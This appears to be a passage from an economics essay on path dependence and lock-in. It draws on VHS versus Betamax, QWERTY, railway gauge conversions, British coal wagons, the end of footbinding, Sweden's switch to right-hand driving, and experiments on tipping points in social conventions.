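Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and faced almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. Arthur later used Betamax's contest with VHS as an example of increasing returns. He suggested that if Betamax was technically superior, as many people believed, the market had not produced the best outcome.

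The history in Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* gives little support to the belief that Betamax was better than VHS. The two machines were technically very similar, but Sony had chosen a paperback-sized cassette for Betamax, which at first recorded for only an hour. The larger VHS cassette held more tape. RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. By mid-1979 it was ahead by more than two to one. *Consumer Reports* reviewers preferred the VHS picture twice, preferred the Betamax picture once, and found no difference once.

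Sony's early lead did not lock in the market. Buyers wanted to record whole films and football games, and most households had not yet bought a recorder, so they had no tapes or equipment to abandon.

Longer playing time does not by itself explain why Betamax almost disappeared. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Puffert draws on research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard. Later, video rental shops stocked more films for the format with more users, which gave new buyers another reason to choose it. The rental market developed too late to explain how VHS got ahead, but it helps explain why Sony eventually gave up.

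Liebowitz and Margolis are therefore right that the worse product did not win, but increasing returns did help turn VHS's lead into near-total control of the market, as Cusumano and colleagues argue. Deliberate decisions also mattered. Sony went ahead with Betamax without major partners, while JVC shared VHS with several competitors. Liebowitz and Margolis treat such planning as an alternative to path dependence, but plans made with poor foresight can also shape a market for a long time.

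Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lasting lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory markets and found none. They concluded that the danger of such lock-in "lies more in the minds of theorists". This is good evidence that people can leave an inferior product when switching is easy, but an experiment can hardly reproduce the months of practice that make a typist reluctant to change keyboards.

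### What is left of the case

QWERTY is still a sound example of persistence. Its layout solved a problem on a machine that went out of use long ago, and nobody could explain why it is on laptops without knowing that history. Reasonable evidence also suggests that it reduces typing speed modestly, probably by 2 to 10 percent. But nobody has shown that switching would have been worthwhile for people who could already type, and the best-known evidence that it would came from a badly flawed trial.

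Computers have since made it possible to test which obstacle matters most. In the 1980s the Apple IIc had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak, and almost any computer can now do the same in software. Few people have switched. Equipment is no longer the obstacle, which leaves mostly their own training and the nuisance of finding QWERTY on every other keyboard they use. Liebowitz and Margolis take the small number of converts as a sign that Dvorak has little to offer. The small number is equally consistent with a real advantage of about 5 percent, which is too small to justify months of slow typing.

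Children who have not yet learned to type would not need retraining to use Dvorak. If it had been the standard all along, they could have had its small advantage without any extra effort. Today, learning Dvorak would put them out of step with everyone else unless adults retrained. Each new generation therefore goes without that advantage, although nobody in it would gain much by adopting Dvorak alone.

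### Why economists argue about a keyboard

The dispute became heated because of its implications for government. The economist Paul Krugman wrote, "In QWERTY worlds, markets can't be trusted." According to Reason, an outside brief that cited QWERTY apparently helped persuade Judge Stanley Sporkin to reject a settlement between the US government and Microsoft in the 1990s, though he was later overruled. Liebowitz and Margolis feared that officials would use a false story about typewriters to justify overriding consumers' choices.

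Both sides' arguments can be correct about the same technology, because they concern decisions made at different times. Suppose a country chose a payment system 30 years ago that now costs its users 100 million euros a year more than the alternative would. Choosing the alternative at the start would have cost only 10 million more, so the original choice was poor. Replacing the system today would cost 3 billion. At 5 percent interest, saving 100 million a year forever is worth 2 billion, so the country should keep the system it has, because switching would waste 1 billion.

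However, the answer depends on the cost of switching, which can change. If engineers built a gateway between the two systems that reduced the cost to 1 billion, the country should switch. So even if staying is efficient today, the original choice may have been bad, and it may still be worth looking for a cheaper way to switch. Arthur's advice to support a favourite at the outset would have saved this country a great deal, but at that stage a government may know no more about which choice will turn out to be better than the typing schools of the 1880s did.

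## Railway gauges and British coal wagons

Railways provide better evidence than keyboards on the cost of switching, because many railways changed gauge and some published what they spent. Most changed to 4 feet 8½ inches (1,435 millimetres), a width that came from a small group of coal lines near Newcastle, in north-east England.

### How a colliery gauge spread

The engineer George Stephenson ran early experiments with steam locomotives on those lines, where the rails were 4 feet 8 inches apart. He kept that width for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first designed only for steam locomotives, which opened in 1830, except for an extra half inch to give the wheels more room. Stephenson's main rivals for the contract wanted a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. If they had won, the railway's gauge would almost surely have been different, according to Puffert's *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*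 (2001).

Engineers elsewhere copied the Liverpool and Manchester as the best railway of its day, but some matched its gauge only roughly. In 1832 New York's railroad commissioners reported that the rails should be "about five feet" apart, and Americans who had visited England introduced four gauges within a range of three and a half inches. The promoters of Ohio's Mad River and Lake Erie Railroad reportedly liked the whistle of a locomotive left over from a cancelled order, so they built their track to its gauge of 4 feet 10 inches.

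The first line in a region usually used the gauge its engineer was used to, and nearly every later line took the gauge of the lines it would connect with. The Mad River line happened to grow into a network, so most of Ohio ended up with its gauge, although the state's first two railways had used other gauges. In the South, most of the pioneering lines used Stephenson's gauge, but Charleston merchants promoted a long route to the Mississippi at 5 feet (1,524 millimetres, as in Finland), and other lines joined it. By the mid-1860s the eastern half of North America had nine gauge regions. From an average point on the network, a train could reach only 18 percent of the track without meeting a different gauge, as Puffert calculates in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (2000).

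In Arthur's race between two technologies, users care about the total number of adopters, so one technology takes the whole market. Railway builders care mostly about the gauges of the lines theirs will meet. Puffert simulated this with two gauges and 256 railway lines, built in random order on a grid. The builder of each new line chose a gauge based on their own preference, the gauges of neighbouring lines and the size of those lines' networks. Once the grid was full, lines converted to the other gauge if the gain would exceed the conversion cost.

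Of 1,600 runs, 79 percent ended with a single gauge and the rest with regions of different gauges. On average, about two-thirds of later lines adopted the gauge of the first one. In one run, Puffert altered the lines' preferences just enough to switch a single line from broad gauge to narrow. Neighbouring lines built later matched it, and the whole grid ended up narrow when it would otherwise have been mostly broad. When he raised conversion costs by half, only 47 percent of runs ended with one gauge.

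Most railway engineers would now choose a somewhat broader gauge than Stephenson's, but they do not think the gain would be large. Using several gauges has cost railways much more than settling on a slightly narrow one.

### Gateways between gauges

In the 1850s, workers moved freight between trains by hand wherever two gauges met, with some help from cranes. This transshipment delayed each load by a full day, according to *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019). By the 1870s, many railways had steam hoists that lifted a car off its bogies, the wheeled frames underneath, so that workers could fit a set of another gauge. Each car took only a few minutes, but a whole train took much longer, and the railway needed yards full of spare bogies. Cars on mismatched bogies also had to run slowly and could tip over on curves. The Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific,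 a southern railway, spent $33,355 on its breaks of gauge in 1885, or 21 percent of its net income.

A third rail let trains of two gauges share a route. The Erie Railroad, a 6-foot line across southern New York, finished adding one to its main line in 1878. More than 20 companies with 1,500 miles of branch lines could then convert when it suited them, because the main line would connect with either gauge. Locomotives that could not be converted stayed in use until they wore out. Britain's Great Western Railway, built with a 7-foot gauge by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, also used a third rail on its main routes and converted in stages from 1868. Workers converted the last 213 miles over a weekend in May 1892, according to Network Rail's *Why the end of the gauge war didn't standardise Britain's railway* (2021).

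These gateways made the transition easier, but a gateway can also reduce the pressure to complete the change. Suppose a break of gauge costs a railway $100,000 a year and converting would cost $1 million. At 5 percent interest, permanently removing the break is worth $2 million, so the railway should convert. If a cheap hoist cuts the yearly cost to $40,000, removing the break is worth only $800,000, so the railway keeps its gauge. Years later, traffic has tripled and the break costs $120,000 a year even with the hoist. Removing it is now worth $2.4 million, but the railway has built so much more track that converting would cost $3 million.

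Canada's Grand Trunk Railway used a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. From 1869 it tried adjustable wheels on cars that crossed into the United States, but they worked badly, and in 1872 the company decided to convert. Better wheels would have given it a reason to keep its own gauge for longer. In the southern United States, the mileage of 5-foot track more than doubled between 1865 and 1885, while hoists handled the traffic at the region's borders. The South could still convert despite this growth because its rails were cheap to move.

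### Two days in 1886

By the early 1880s the South was the only large region whose gauge differed from that of its neighbours. Lines with much to gain from northern traffic began to abandon the 5-foot gauge, including the Illinois Central's route to New Orleans in 1881 and the Mobile & Ohio in 1885. These changes created new breaks of gauge inside the South and put competing lines at a disadvantage.

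Most of the other large southern railways belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which they and the steamship companies had formed in 1875 after a series of price wars. It set freight rates and gave each company a fixed share of the traffic on routes where members competed. Inspectors checked how members weighed and classified freight, and members refused to exchange through traffic with railways that stayed out. At the association's convention in July 1885, the member railways agreed to convert the following year. In February 1886 they chose May 31 and June 1 as the dates, so that no line would have a different gauge from its neighbours for long. They also chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches to match the Pennsylvania Railroad, which was close enough to Stephenson's gauge for trains to use both.

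C. H. Hudson of the East Tennessee, Virginia & Georgia system described the preparations in a paper reprinted in Scientific American Supplement as *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886*. Only one rail had to move, by three inches. Beforehand, crews pulled out many of the spikes on its inner side and drove new ones three inches further in, leaving them sticking up about an inch. On the day of the change, they could pull the remaining spikes, push the rail across and fasten it. Workshops pressed wheels inward along their axles and bent the brake hangers to match. On April 20 Hudson's company practised by converting about 100 miles of quiet track in Alabama. About a week before the main change, it converted another 200 miles and brought in men from other divisions to learn.

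On the day of the change, work generally began at 3:30 in the morning. A typical gang had six men to pull spikes, four to move the rail, twelve to drive spikes, and two to push the cars and carry water. One gang changed five miles in five hours and ten minutes, but Hudson noticed that men slowed down after five or six miles. Each man received $1.50, however early he finished. Some railways offered prizes for speed, which encouraged gangs to put in too few spikes. Hudson's company had its daytime passenger trains running by 10 or 11 o'clock, though freight across the South stopped for about three days.

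Railways converted about 13,000 miles of track on the two main dates and roughly 1,500 more within a few days. Hudson estimated the total cost at $1.33 million, or about $92 a mile, including work on some 1,800 locomotives and 45,000 cars. He extrapolated this from two systems with a quarter of the mileage and left out the new locomotives that companies bought to replace those not worth converting. Track labour on the day of the change cost only about $140,000.

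### Why the railways needed each other

Gross uses a model of two connecting lines, one at the edge of the South and one further inside, to explain why the railways had not done the work earlier even though it was so cheap. In the model, 10,000 tons of northern freight a year go to towns on the border line, and 30,000 tons cross it to reach towns on the interior line. Every change of gauge costs $1 a ton, and the two companies split that cost equally on freight that uses both lines. Converting costs each company the equivalent of $12,000 a year.

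| Who converts | Border line's yearly gain | Interior line's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 |
| Border line only | –$2,000 | $0 |
| Interior line only | –$15,000 | –$27,000 |
| Both | $13,000 | $3,000 |

If only the border line converts, it saves $10,000 on freight for its own towns, which does not cover the cost. The rest of the freight still has to change gauge further down the line. If only the interior line converts, its freight has to change gauge twice. Both companies gain if they convert together, but keeping their current gauge is also stable.

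Two companies should find it easy to coordinate a change of gauge. As in Farrell and Saloner's model, the border line could change first, knowing that the other would then want to follow. Coordination was harder in the South, where 14 major railways remained and each depended on several others.

Gross adds that competition could have removed the reward for converting. If a second pair of lines served the same inland towns and both pairs converted, price competition would lower freight rates by the dollar a ton they had saved, and nobody would recover the $12,000. A cartel that fixed rates would let them keep the saving. In Gross's view, the cartel therefore gave the railways a place to plan the change and a way to pay for it.

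### What happened to freight and prices

Gross tested the effects with the cartel's own traffic records, which cover merchandise shipments on 52 routes from four northern ports to 13 southern cities, for three years before the change and four years after it. Steamships never had to deal with the difference in gauge, so he compared rail with steamship traffic on each route. He also compared short routes with long ones, because a break of gauge adds the same cost to any journey and so matters more on a short one.

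On the shortest quarter of the routes, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 percent. On the longest quarter, it fell from 23 to 19 percent, a change that could be due to chance. For the shortest route, about 500 miles, Gross estimates that rail traffic rose by 50 percent and steamship traffic fell by 30 percent. The effect disappears at roughly 700 to 750 miles. The steamships are an imperfect comparison because they lost business to the railways, so Gross also analysed market shares directly and got similar results.

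Total shipments grew no faster on short routes than on long ones, which suggests that the new gauge moved freight from ships to trains without creating much new trade. Freight rates did not fall either. Gross found rates for 13 classes of goods on each of 36 routes, and the only changes between March 1886 and July 1887 were small increases on two routes.

Investors expected the railways to benefit. By the end of June 1886, shares in the Louisville & Nashville, the largest southern railway, had gained 17 percentage points more than expected from the movement of other railway shares. Gross found a similar pattern for another railway that crossed the region's border, but not for lines in the interior.

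The evidence that freight moved from ships to trains is strong, but the evidence on total trade is weaker. An equal rise on short and long routes would not show up in the comparison, and four years may have been too short for new trade to develop. Gross thinks the cartel's fixed prices probably explain much of the result. Shippers got faster service at the old rates, and the railways kept the savings.

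It is harder to show that the South needed a cartel to convert. The Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio were not members and had already converted. Competition also pushed railways to convert, because a line with a break of gauge lost traffic to rivals without one. Gross's example of identical competitors leaves out this pressure. Puffert finds that railways elsewhere in North America coordinated their gauges by other means. The Pennsylvania Railroad leased lines across Ohio and brought their gauge closer to its own, and two American railways helped pay for a third rail through Ontario. Gross accepts that the South might eventually have converted without the cartel, though perhaps later and more gradually. The cartel probably made the change faster and more orderly, but it kept customers from getting lower rates.

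### Where several gauges remain

Some countries changed gauge early, while their networks were small. The Netherlands and the German state of Baden had chosen broad gauges, and both converted in the 1850s. Spain also chose a broad gauge, but it exchanged little traffic with the rest of Europe until its network had become expensive to change. In 2001 Puffert gave an estimate of $5 billion for converting it. By then Spain had begun renewing track with concrete sleepers that fit either gauge, which makes a later conversion cheaper. It had also built its high-speed lines to Stephenson's gauge so that they could one day connect with France, which created a break of gauge inside Spain.

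In 2000, India had broad-gauge, metre-gauge and narrower lines. Such a mixture can be reasonable, because narrow railways can take sharper curves and so need fewer bridges and tunnels in rugged country. It becomes a problem later, when more traffic has to cross from one network to the other. India had made substantial progress in reducing its diversity of gauges by 2001, but Puffert's *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History* still describes breaks of gauge within India and Australia as expensive burdens on commerce.

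Australia nearly avoided mismatched gauges. In the early 1850s New South Wales chose 5 feet 3 inches and persuaded Victoria and South Australia to do the same. It then hired a new chief engineer, who preferred Stephenson's gauge, and switched to that. Victoria, which had already ordered equipment, asked the British colonial administration to intervene, but the administration refused on principle. Fixing the mismatch in 1853 would have cost an estimated £15,000 to £20,000. The estimate had risen to £2.4 million by 1897 and £12.1 million by 1913.

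The Australian governments spent decades arguing over how to divide the cost of conversion. In North America, a private company that wanted a neighbouring railway to change gauge could lease it, buy it or pay it to convert, but an Australian state government could hardly take over a neighbouring state's railways. Between 1957 and 1982 the national government paid for new standard-gauge routes linking the state capitals, and Victoria and South Australia converted their most important lines in the 1990s.

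### Britain's coal wagons

Britain had adopted a standard railway gauge by 1892, but its railways kept hauling coal in small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Veblen had blamed the terminals and sidings built for small wagons. In *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"* (2001), the historian Peter Scott gave more weight to who owned the wagons.

Many of Britain's coal wagons belonged to collieries and other private owners, an arrangement that had suited both the collieries and the railways in the mid-nineteenth century. Regulations protected these owners from exploitation by the railways. According to Puffert's summary of Scott's findings, by the early twentieth century a railway had to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. Many of the wagons had outdated brakes and were in poor condition. Scott estimated that larger,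 modern wagons under the railways' control, with track and terminals to match, would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. The investment would have earned an estimated social return, which counts everyone's gains and costs, of about 24 percent a year.

The railways could not have earned that return themselves. Suppose new wagons cost £100,000 and save £24,000 a year, in line with Scott's estimate, but the railway must also pay £100,000 in compensation for the old ones. The railway then earns 12 percent on its £200,000, while the return for the country is still 24 percent, because the compensation only moves money from the railway to the wagon owners.

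Replacing the wagons gradually would have been worse, because a railway saved little until most of the old ones were gone. If it replaced half of them for £50,000, paid another £50,000 in compensation and saved only £6,000 a year, its return would be 6 percent. It could not simply convert its own wagons and wait, because other owners' old wagons would keep arriving.

The economic historian Va Nee L. Van Vleck defended the small wagons in *Delivering coal by road and rail in Britain* (1997), arguing that they saved money after the coal left the railway. A merchant or factory could take small deliveries by rail as needed, while larger wagons would have meant more storage and more expensive road haulage. Scott replied in *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons* (1999) and, according to Puffert, showed that few coal users benefited from small deliveries.

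Van Vleck and Scott also estimated the savings from different changes. Van Vleck's lower estimate assumed that wagon ownership and regulations would not change, while Scott included the savings from changing them. His figures are therefore the better guide to what the whole system cost Britain, whereas hers are closer to what a railway could have gained by buying bigger wagons under the existing rules.

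After the Second World War the government nationalized both the railways and the collieries, and replacement of the small wagons soon followed. Because the state now owned both, neither had to compensate the other before wagons could be scrapped. Whether the wagons count as third-degree path dependence depends on whether the gain justified the cost of changing the institutions, a question Puffert says Scott did not address.

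Spain's gauge and Britain's wagons both lasted because change was expensive, but the expenses differed. Spain would have to pay for labour, track and trains, so anything that makes this work cheaper, such as sleepers that fit both gauges, makes conversion more likely. In Britain, much of the railways' expense was compensation required by law. A change in the owners' rights could have removed that expense without any new technology, which cheaper wagons would not have done.

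In *Path dependence, fragmented property rights and the slow diffusion of high throughput technologies* (2006), Scott identifies a similar obstacle in British coal mines. Many separate landowners held the royalty rights, and he argues that this division kept mining companies from concentrating their workings. Without large, concentrated workings, the companies could not introduce modern haulage, even though the machinery existed.

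## Conventions that ended: footbinding, Sweden's driving side and laboratory groups

A railway that changes gauge has to move its rails and rebuild its wheels. Other arrangements need almost no equipment and last mainly because people expect each other to keep to them, such as a club's habit of meeting on Tuesdays. Such conventions can last a long time even though ending them requires little rebuilding, as with footbinding, which lasted in China for about a thousand years.

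### Footbinding and the marriage market

A mother usually began binding her daughter's feet when the girl was between five and eight. She bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole toward the heel and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night, aiming for a length of about four inches. The pain lasted for years, and infections were common. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) reports that between 50 and 80 percent of Chinese women had bound feet in the 1830s, depending on the place.

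Mackie, a political scientist, thinks footbinding began as a way for emperors and rich men to control their many wives and concubines, then spread down the social scale as families competed to marry their daughters upward. It outlived those origins because parents believed that no respectable family would take a bride with natural feet. Even parents who thought footbinding useless did it, because a family that stopped alone would put its daughter's marriage at risk. The Manchu emperors tried to ban it in 1665, with severe penalties, but failed entirely.

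In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise mattered as much as the first because it supplied husbands for the daughters. Chinese reformers adopted the idea, and a society founded in Shanghai in 1897 grew to 300,000 members. The reformers also publicized the harm that binding did and pointed out that the rest of the world managed without it. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, binding fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919, according to Mackie's figures.

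Mackie explains the speed with a diagram, roughly as follows. Suppose a family can marry its children into 100 others. Binding is worth 12 units to the family when all the others bind, and slightly more as they stop, because bound feet then stand out. Natural feet are worth nothing to a family that stops alone, but gain 0.4 units for each other family that has stopped. A successful publicity campaign takes 4 units off the value of binding and adds 2 to the value of natural feet.

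| Other families that have stopped | Binding, before campaign | Natural feet, before campaign | Binding, after campaign | Natural feet, after campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 20 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 35 | 15.5 | 14 | 11.5 | 16 |
| 40 | 16 | 16 | 12 | 18 |
| 100 | 22 | 40 | 18 | 42 |

Before the campaign, no family gains by stopping alone. But if 36 families stop together, each has 35 others to marry into and gets 14 units, compared with 12 when everyone was binding. Families therefore gain by joining the association long before most people have changed their minds. Families outside it still prefer to bind until 40 others have stopped. The campaign lowers that threshold to 20, and because 36 families have already stopped, everyone else now stops too.

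Publicity alone would not have been enough in this example, because a family acting alone would still get 8 units from binding and 2 from natural feet. The pledge also has to hold for a while, because before the campaign a member who secretly went back to binding would get 15.5 units instead of 14. Mackie thinks families kept their word because breaking a public promise would have damaged their honour.

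### Spinning and weaving

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates doubt that marriage was the main reason for footbinding in the villages where most Chinese people lived. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), they draw on interviews with 1,800 elderly women and argue that binding made young girls sit still and work with their hands. One woman from Shaanxi told them that her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field when she was seven, warning that otherwise nobody would want her. Her mother then made her walk home, sit down and spin thread.

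That mother gave marriage as her reason, as many did, but she seems to have been wrong. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) covers 7,314 rural women. Of those who married by 1949, a third had never had bound feet. About 99 percent of the women interviewed had married. Melissa Brown, an anthropologist who worked on the study, told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that women with bound feet were more likely to marry into a richer family in only two of the 28 counties examined.

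This weakens Mackie's account less than it might seem to. A convention depends on what people expect, and parents who always bind their daughters' feet don't find out that their fears about leaving them unbound are exaggerated. Mackie calls this a belief trap. Most of the women in the surveys also grew up in the twentieth century, when footbinding was already in decline, so their marriages are weak evidence about what would have happened to a girl with natural feet in 1850.

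The evidence that handwork mattered is more direct. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, analysed surveys of more than 7,000 women from 12 inland provinces. Girls who made goods for sale were more likely to have bound feet, after allowing for birth year, county and family wealth. In places, factory thread arriving by rail or improved roads became so cheap that raw cotton sold for more than homespun yarn. Spinning at home was then worthless, which removed one reason for keeping a girl seated. This could explain why footbinding ended at different times in different counties.

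The effect of handwork was modest, however. In Sichuan, the province with the most data, commercial handwork raised the odds that a girl had bound feet by about 65 percent, roughly as much as being born three years earlier. Across the other 11 provinces, the estimate was similar but less certain. Most of the decline in footbinding therefore had some other cause, or came from changes in the village economy that a question about one girl's work does not measure.

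Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips also found that girls who had heard of a government ban were as likely to have bound feet as girls who had not. This is some evidence that bans had little effect, although it concerns what the daughters knew, not their parents. The finding does not test whether the pledge societies had an effect. Mackie reports that Gates's interviewees almost never remembered meeting any campaign against footbinding, and concedes only that the societies may have influenced villages indirectly.

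The pledges are therefore a plausible cause in the coastal cities, where the societies were active and footbinding ended early. But factories were opening in the same cities in the same years, and nobody has survey data that could separate their effect from that of the pledges. In the inland villages, the falling value of girls' handwork is the better supported explanation. It also doesn't require coordination, because each family could respond to the price of thread without waiting for its neighbours.

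### Where the convention model fails

Mackie hoped that pledges could also end female genital cutting, the removal or injury of parts of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. He cites a small 1980 survey of Somali university students in which about 60 percent of both sexes wanted the practice abolished, yet 66 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men planned to have it done to their own daughters. In 1998 Mackie learned that villages in Senegal had devised a similar pledge without knowing of his article. Development agencies later spent millions of dollars a year on programmes in which families publicly declare that they will stop.

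Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested the theory behind these programmes in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, which became a 2015 paper in *Science*. In their version of the theory, a marriage might be worth 10 units to a family, for example, while cutting reduces its payoff by 2. Two families can arrange a marriage only if they both cut or both refuse. If 80 percent of families cut, a family that cuts gets 8 − 2 = 6 units on average and one that does not gets 2, so cutting spreads. If only 40 percent cut, the payoffs are 2 and 6, and cutting dies out. The dividing line is at 60 percent. A community should therefore end up with nearly everyone cutting or nearly no one, and the researchers should find few communities in between.

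The researchers looked for this pattern in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents might not say truthfully whether their daughters had been cut, so the team looked for evidence left by a local custom. Families there put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut and at no other time in her early childhood, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Most cutting takes place by the end of the summer holiday before a girl starts school. In 2013 photographers took pictures of the feet of nearly all the girls entering primary school, and doctors doing routine examinations asked each girl whether and when she had been "purified", the local word for being cut.

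One community had a cutting rate of 100 percent. Rates in the other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap separating a high group from a low one. Families that cut their daughters often lived next door to families that did not. Separate marriage circles within a village might have explained this mixture, so the team also measured attitudes by testing how quickly 2,260 adults associated cut and uncut girls with positive and negative words. The scores formed a single cluster rather than the two that rival norms should have produced.

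Efferson and colleagues leave open the possibility that marriage prospects matter, since some adults in every community said they would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. The results rule out the simple model in which families are alike and each keeps cutting because the others do. Families differ in how strongly they want to cut, for reasons such as religion or ideas about femininity. When the University of Zurich announced the findings, it warned that a public declaration may therefore bring together only those who were already willing to stop.

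Social influence can still be at work in a community where some families have stopped a practice and others have not. An economist interviewed in Colby College's *Beyond the Tipping Point* describes households that differ in how many of their neighbours must stop before they will. Suppose that in a village of 100 families, 30 stop regardless of the others, another 20 stop once 30 have, and the remaining 50 are waiting for 70. The village will stay at 50. It looks as though every family is following its own preference, yet the last 50 are influenced only by their neighbours. A programme that persuaded 20 of them would lead the other 30 to stop, while one that persuaded 10 would change only those 10.

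### Sweden changes sides

Driving on one side of the road fits the simple convention model far better, because every driver has an overwhelming reason to do what the others do. Swedes drove on the left, while drivers in neighbouring Norway and Finland kept to the right. An official committee reported in 1954 that neither side was better in itself, but recommended switching to the right because traffic across the border had nearly doubled in two years, to about 1.6 million crossings.

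Switching sides offered little immediate benefit. In 1953 the police investigated 32,706 road accidents, and the committee could link only 49 of them to Sweden driving on a different side from its neighbours. It expected a change to cause more accidents among the current generation and fewer among later ones. In a referendum on October 16, 1955, 82.9 percent of voters chose to stay on the left and 15.5 percent chose the right, according to *Kungl. Maj:ts proposition till riksdagen angående övergång till högertrafik* (1963), the government bill that later proposed the change.

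The referendum was only advisory. In May 1963 parliament voted for the change by almost six to one, as Baldwin, in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, recounts. Baldwin, an American highway official who was in Stockholm for the switch, also gives a series of cost estimates that show what waiting had done:

| Year of change | Estimated cost in kronor |
|---|---|
| 1943 | 16 million |
| 1946 | 27 million |
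| 1959 | 215 million |
| 1967 | over 600 million |

Inflation explains some of the increase in cost, but Sweden had also acquired many more vehicles, signals and junctions. The final cost of the switch was about $120 million, or some 300 kronor for each of the country's 2 million motor vehicles. A special vehicle tax covered nearly all of it.

More than half of the money went on vehicles, chiefly buses, whose doors would be on the wrong side after the switch. The country replaced or rebuilt most of its 7,700 buses. Private cars needed little except new headlamps, because most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. If car owners had faced the same expense as the bus companies, the total cost would have been many times higher.

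Workers put up or replaced about 220,000 signs, covering many of the new ones until the day of the switch. They painted the new road markings in white beside the old yellow ones, and drivers were to follow the yellow before the switch and the white afterwards. The planners decided against letting people practise because, in simulator tests, drivers who tried driving on the right and then went back to the left made more mistakes than those who had never tried the right.

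Traffic stopped across most of Sweden for five hours early on Sunday, September 3, 1967, and for up to 28 hours in Stockholm. At 5 a.m. drivers moved to the right side of the road. Nearly 150,000 volunteers helped at pedestrian crossings in the first days, and temporary speed limits kept cars slow.

Baldwin reports that in the first two months fatal accidents were well below the usual rate for the season and total accidents were about average, though injuries to people on bicycles and mopeds rose at first. Sweden had 1,077 traffic deaths in 1967, compared with 1,313 in 1965, according to Popular Science. Deaths then rose slowly, but continued to fall relative to the number of cars. The Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes* says accidents were back at their earlier level by 1969. The early improvement probably came from caution and lower speed limits, and is not evidence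 that driving on the right is safer. The switch does show that a whole country could change an ingrained habit in one morning without the heavy casualties many had feared.

Nearly two months later, 57 percent of Swedes approved of the change and 20 percent opposed it. Some may have accepted what they could no longer prevent. But the referendum had asked people to give up a habit that worked, whereas by the time of the poll, going back would have meant another upheaval.

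Sweden's law succeeded where the Manchu ban of 1665 had failed because each Swedish driver could be sure that everyone else would drive on the right that Sunday, and wanted to do the same. A Chinese family that obeyed the ban could not be sure that its neighbours would obey it too, and would not learn for ten years or more whether its daughter could marry. Penalties do not explain the difference. Sweden's new convention also needed little enforcement once drivers had switched, whereas the student users of TikTok would have wanted to return to the app even after their classmates had left.

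### Experiments on changing a group's behaviour

Historians can seldom tell what would have happened without the pledge or the law, but laboratory researchers can put many groups in the same bad situation and try different remedies. Hossain and Morgan found no lasting lock-in to an inferior product, but their markets had only four people, who could choose a platform again in every round. A group that small can leave a bad platform after one or two people experiment.

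Groups of four can get stuck when experimenting costs more. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), the economists Jordi Brandts and David Cooper had four people play employees of a firm. Each hour of work cost an employee 5 units, and each hour put in by whoever worked least earned all four a bonus of 6. An employee who worked ten more hours gained 10 units if the other three did the same, but lost 50 if no one else did. Most groups ended up at low effort.

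Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus, to 8 in some groups and as much as 14 in others. Effort rose, but the large increases worked no better than the small ones. When they later cut the bonus, groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there. A temporary payment can therefore have a permanent effect if the obstacle is only what people expect of each other. In Arthur's race between technologies, by contrast, a subsidy must offset all the improvements the leading technology has already gained.

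A few determined people can also change a convention, as a subsidy can. Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues tested this in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). They formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, pairs of members saw a picture of a face and earned money if they both gave it the same name. After a group had settled on a name, the researchers added activists, who made up between 15 and 35 percent of the group and were told to use a different name every time. The activists won over most of the others when they made up about 25 percent of the group or more, and failed when they made up less.

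A minority can change a group's convention because people judge by their own recent experience. Suppose each person uses whichever name most of their last five partners used. If 25 percent of the group are activists who always use the new name, about one ordinary member in ten will have met at least three activists in the last five rounds and will switch. This makes the new name more common, so others switch too, until the whole group uses it. With 15 percent, fewer than three ordinary members in a hundred switch at first, and use of the new name levels off at about a fifth of the group.

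The 25 percent figure is not a general law. It comes from an experiment in which both names were equally good, nobody was attached to the old one, and the activists did not mind losing money. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler studied groups without such activists. The members' preferences shifted gradually until a different choice would have been better for the group, but anyone who switched early paid a penalty for differing from the others, and many groups never switched.

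Whether a group changes its convention depends heavily on the penalty for being out of step with everyone else. If the new choice is worth 3 units more and the penalty is 10, a member gains by changing only after 35 percent of the others have. If the penalty is 4, the threshold is 12.5 percent. A model of this kind correctly predicted whether a group would abandon its bad norm in 96 percent of cases. When Andreoni and colleagues let members set the penalty themselves, the members often set it too high and stayed stuck. Measures that gave members a shared understanding of the benefits of change helped most groups escape.

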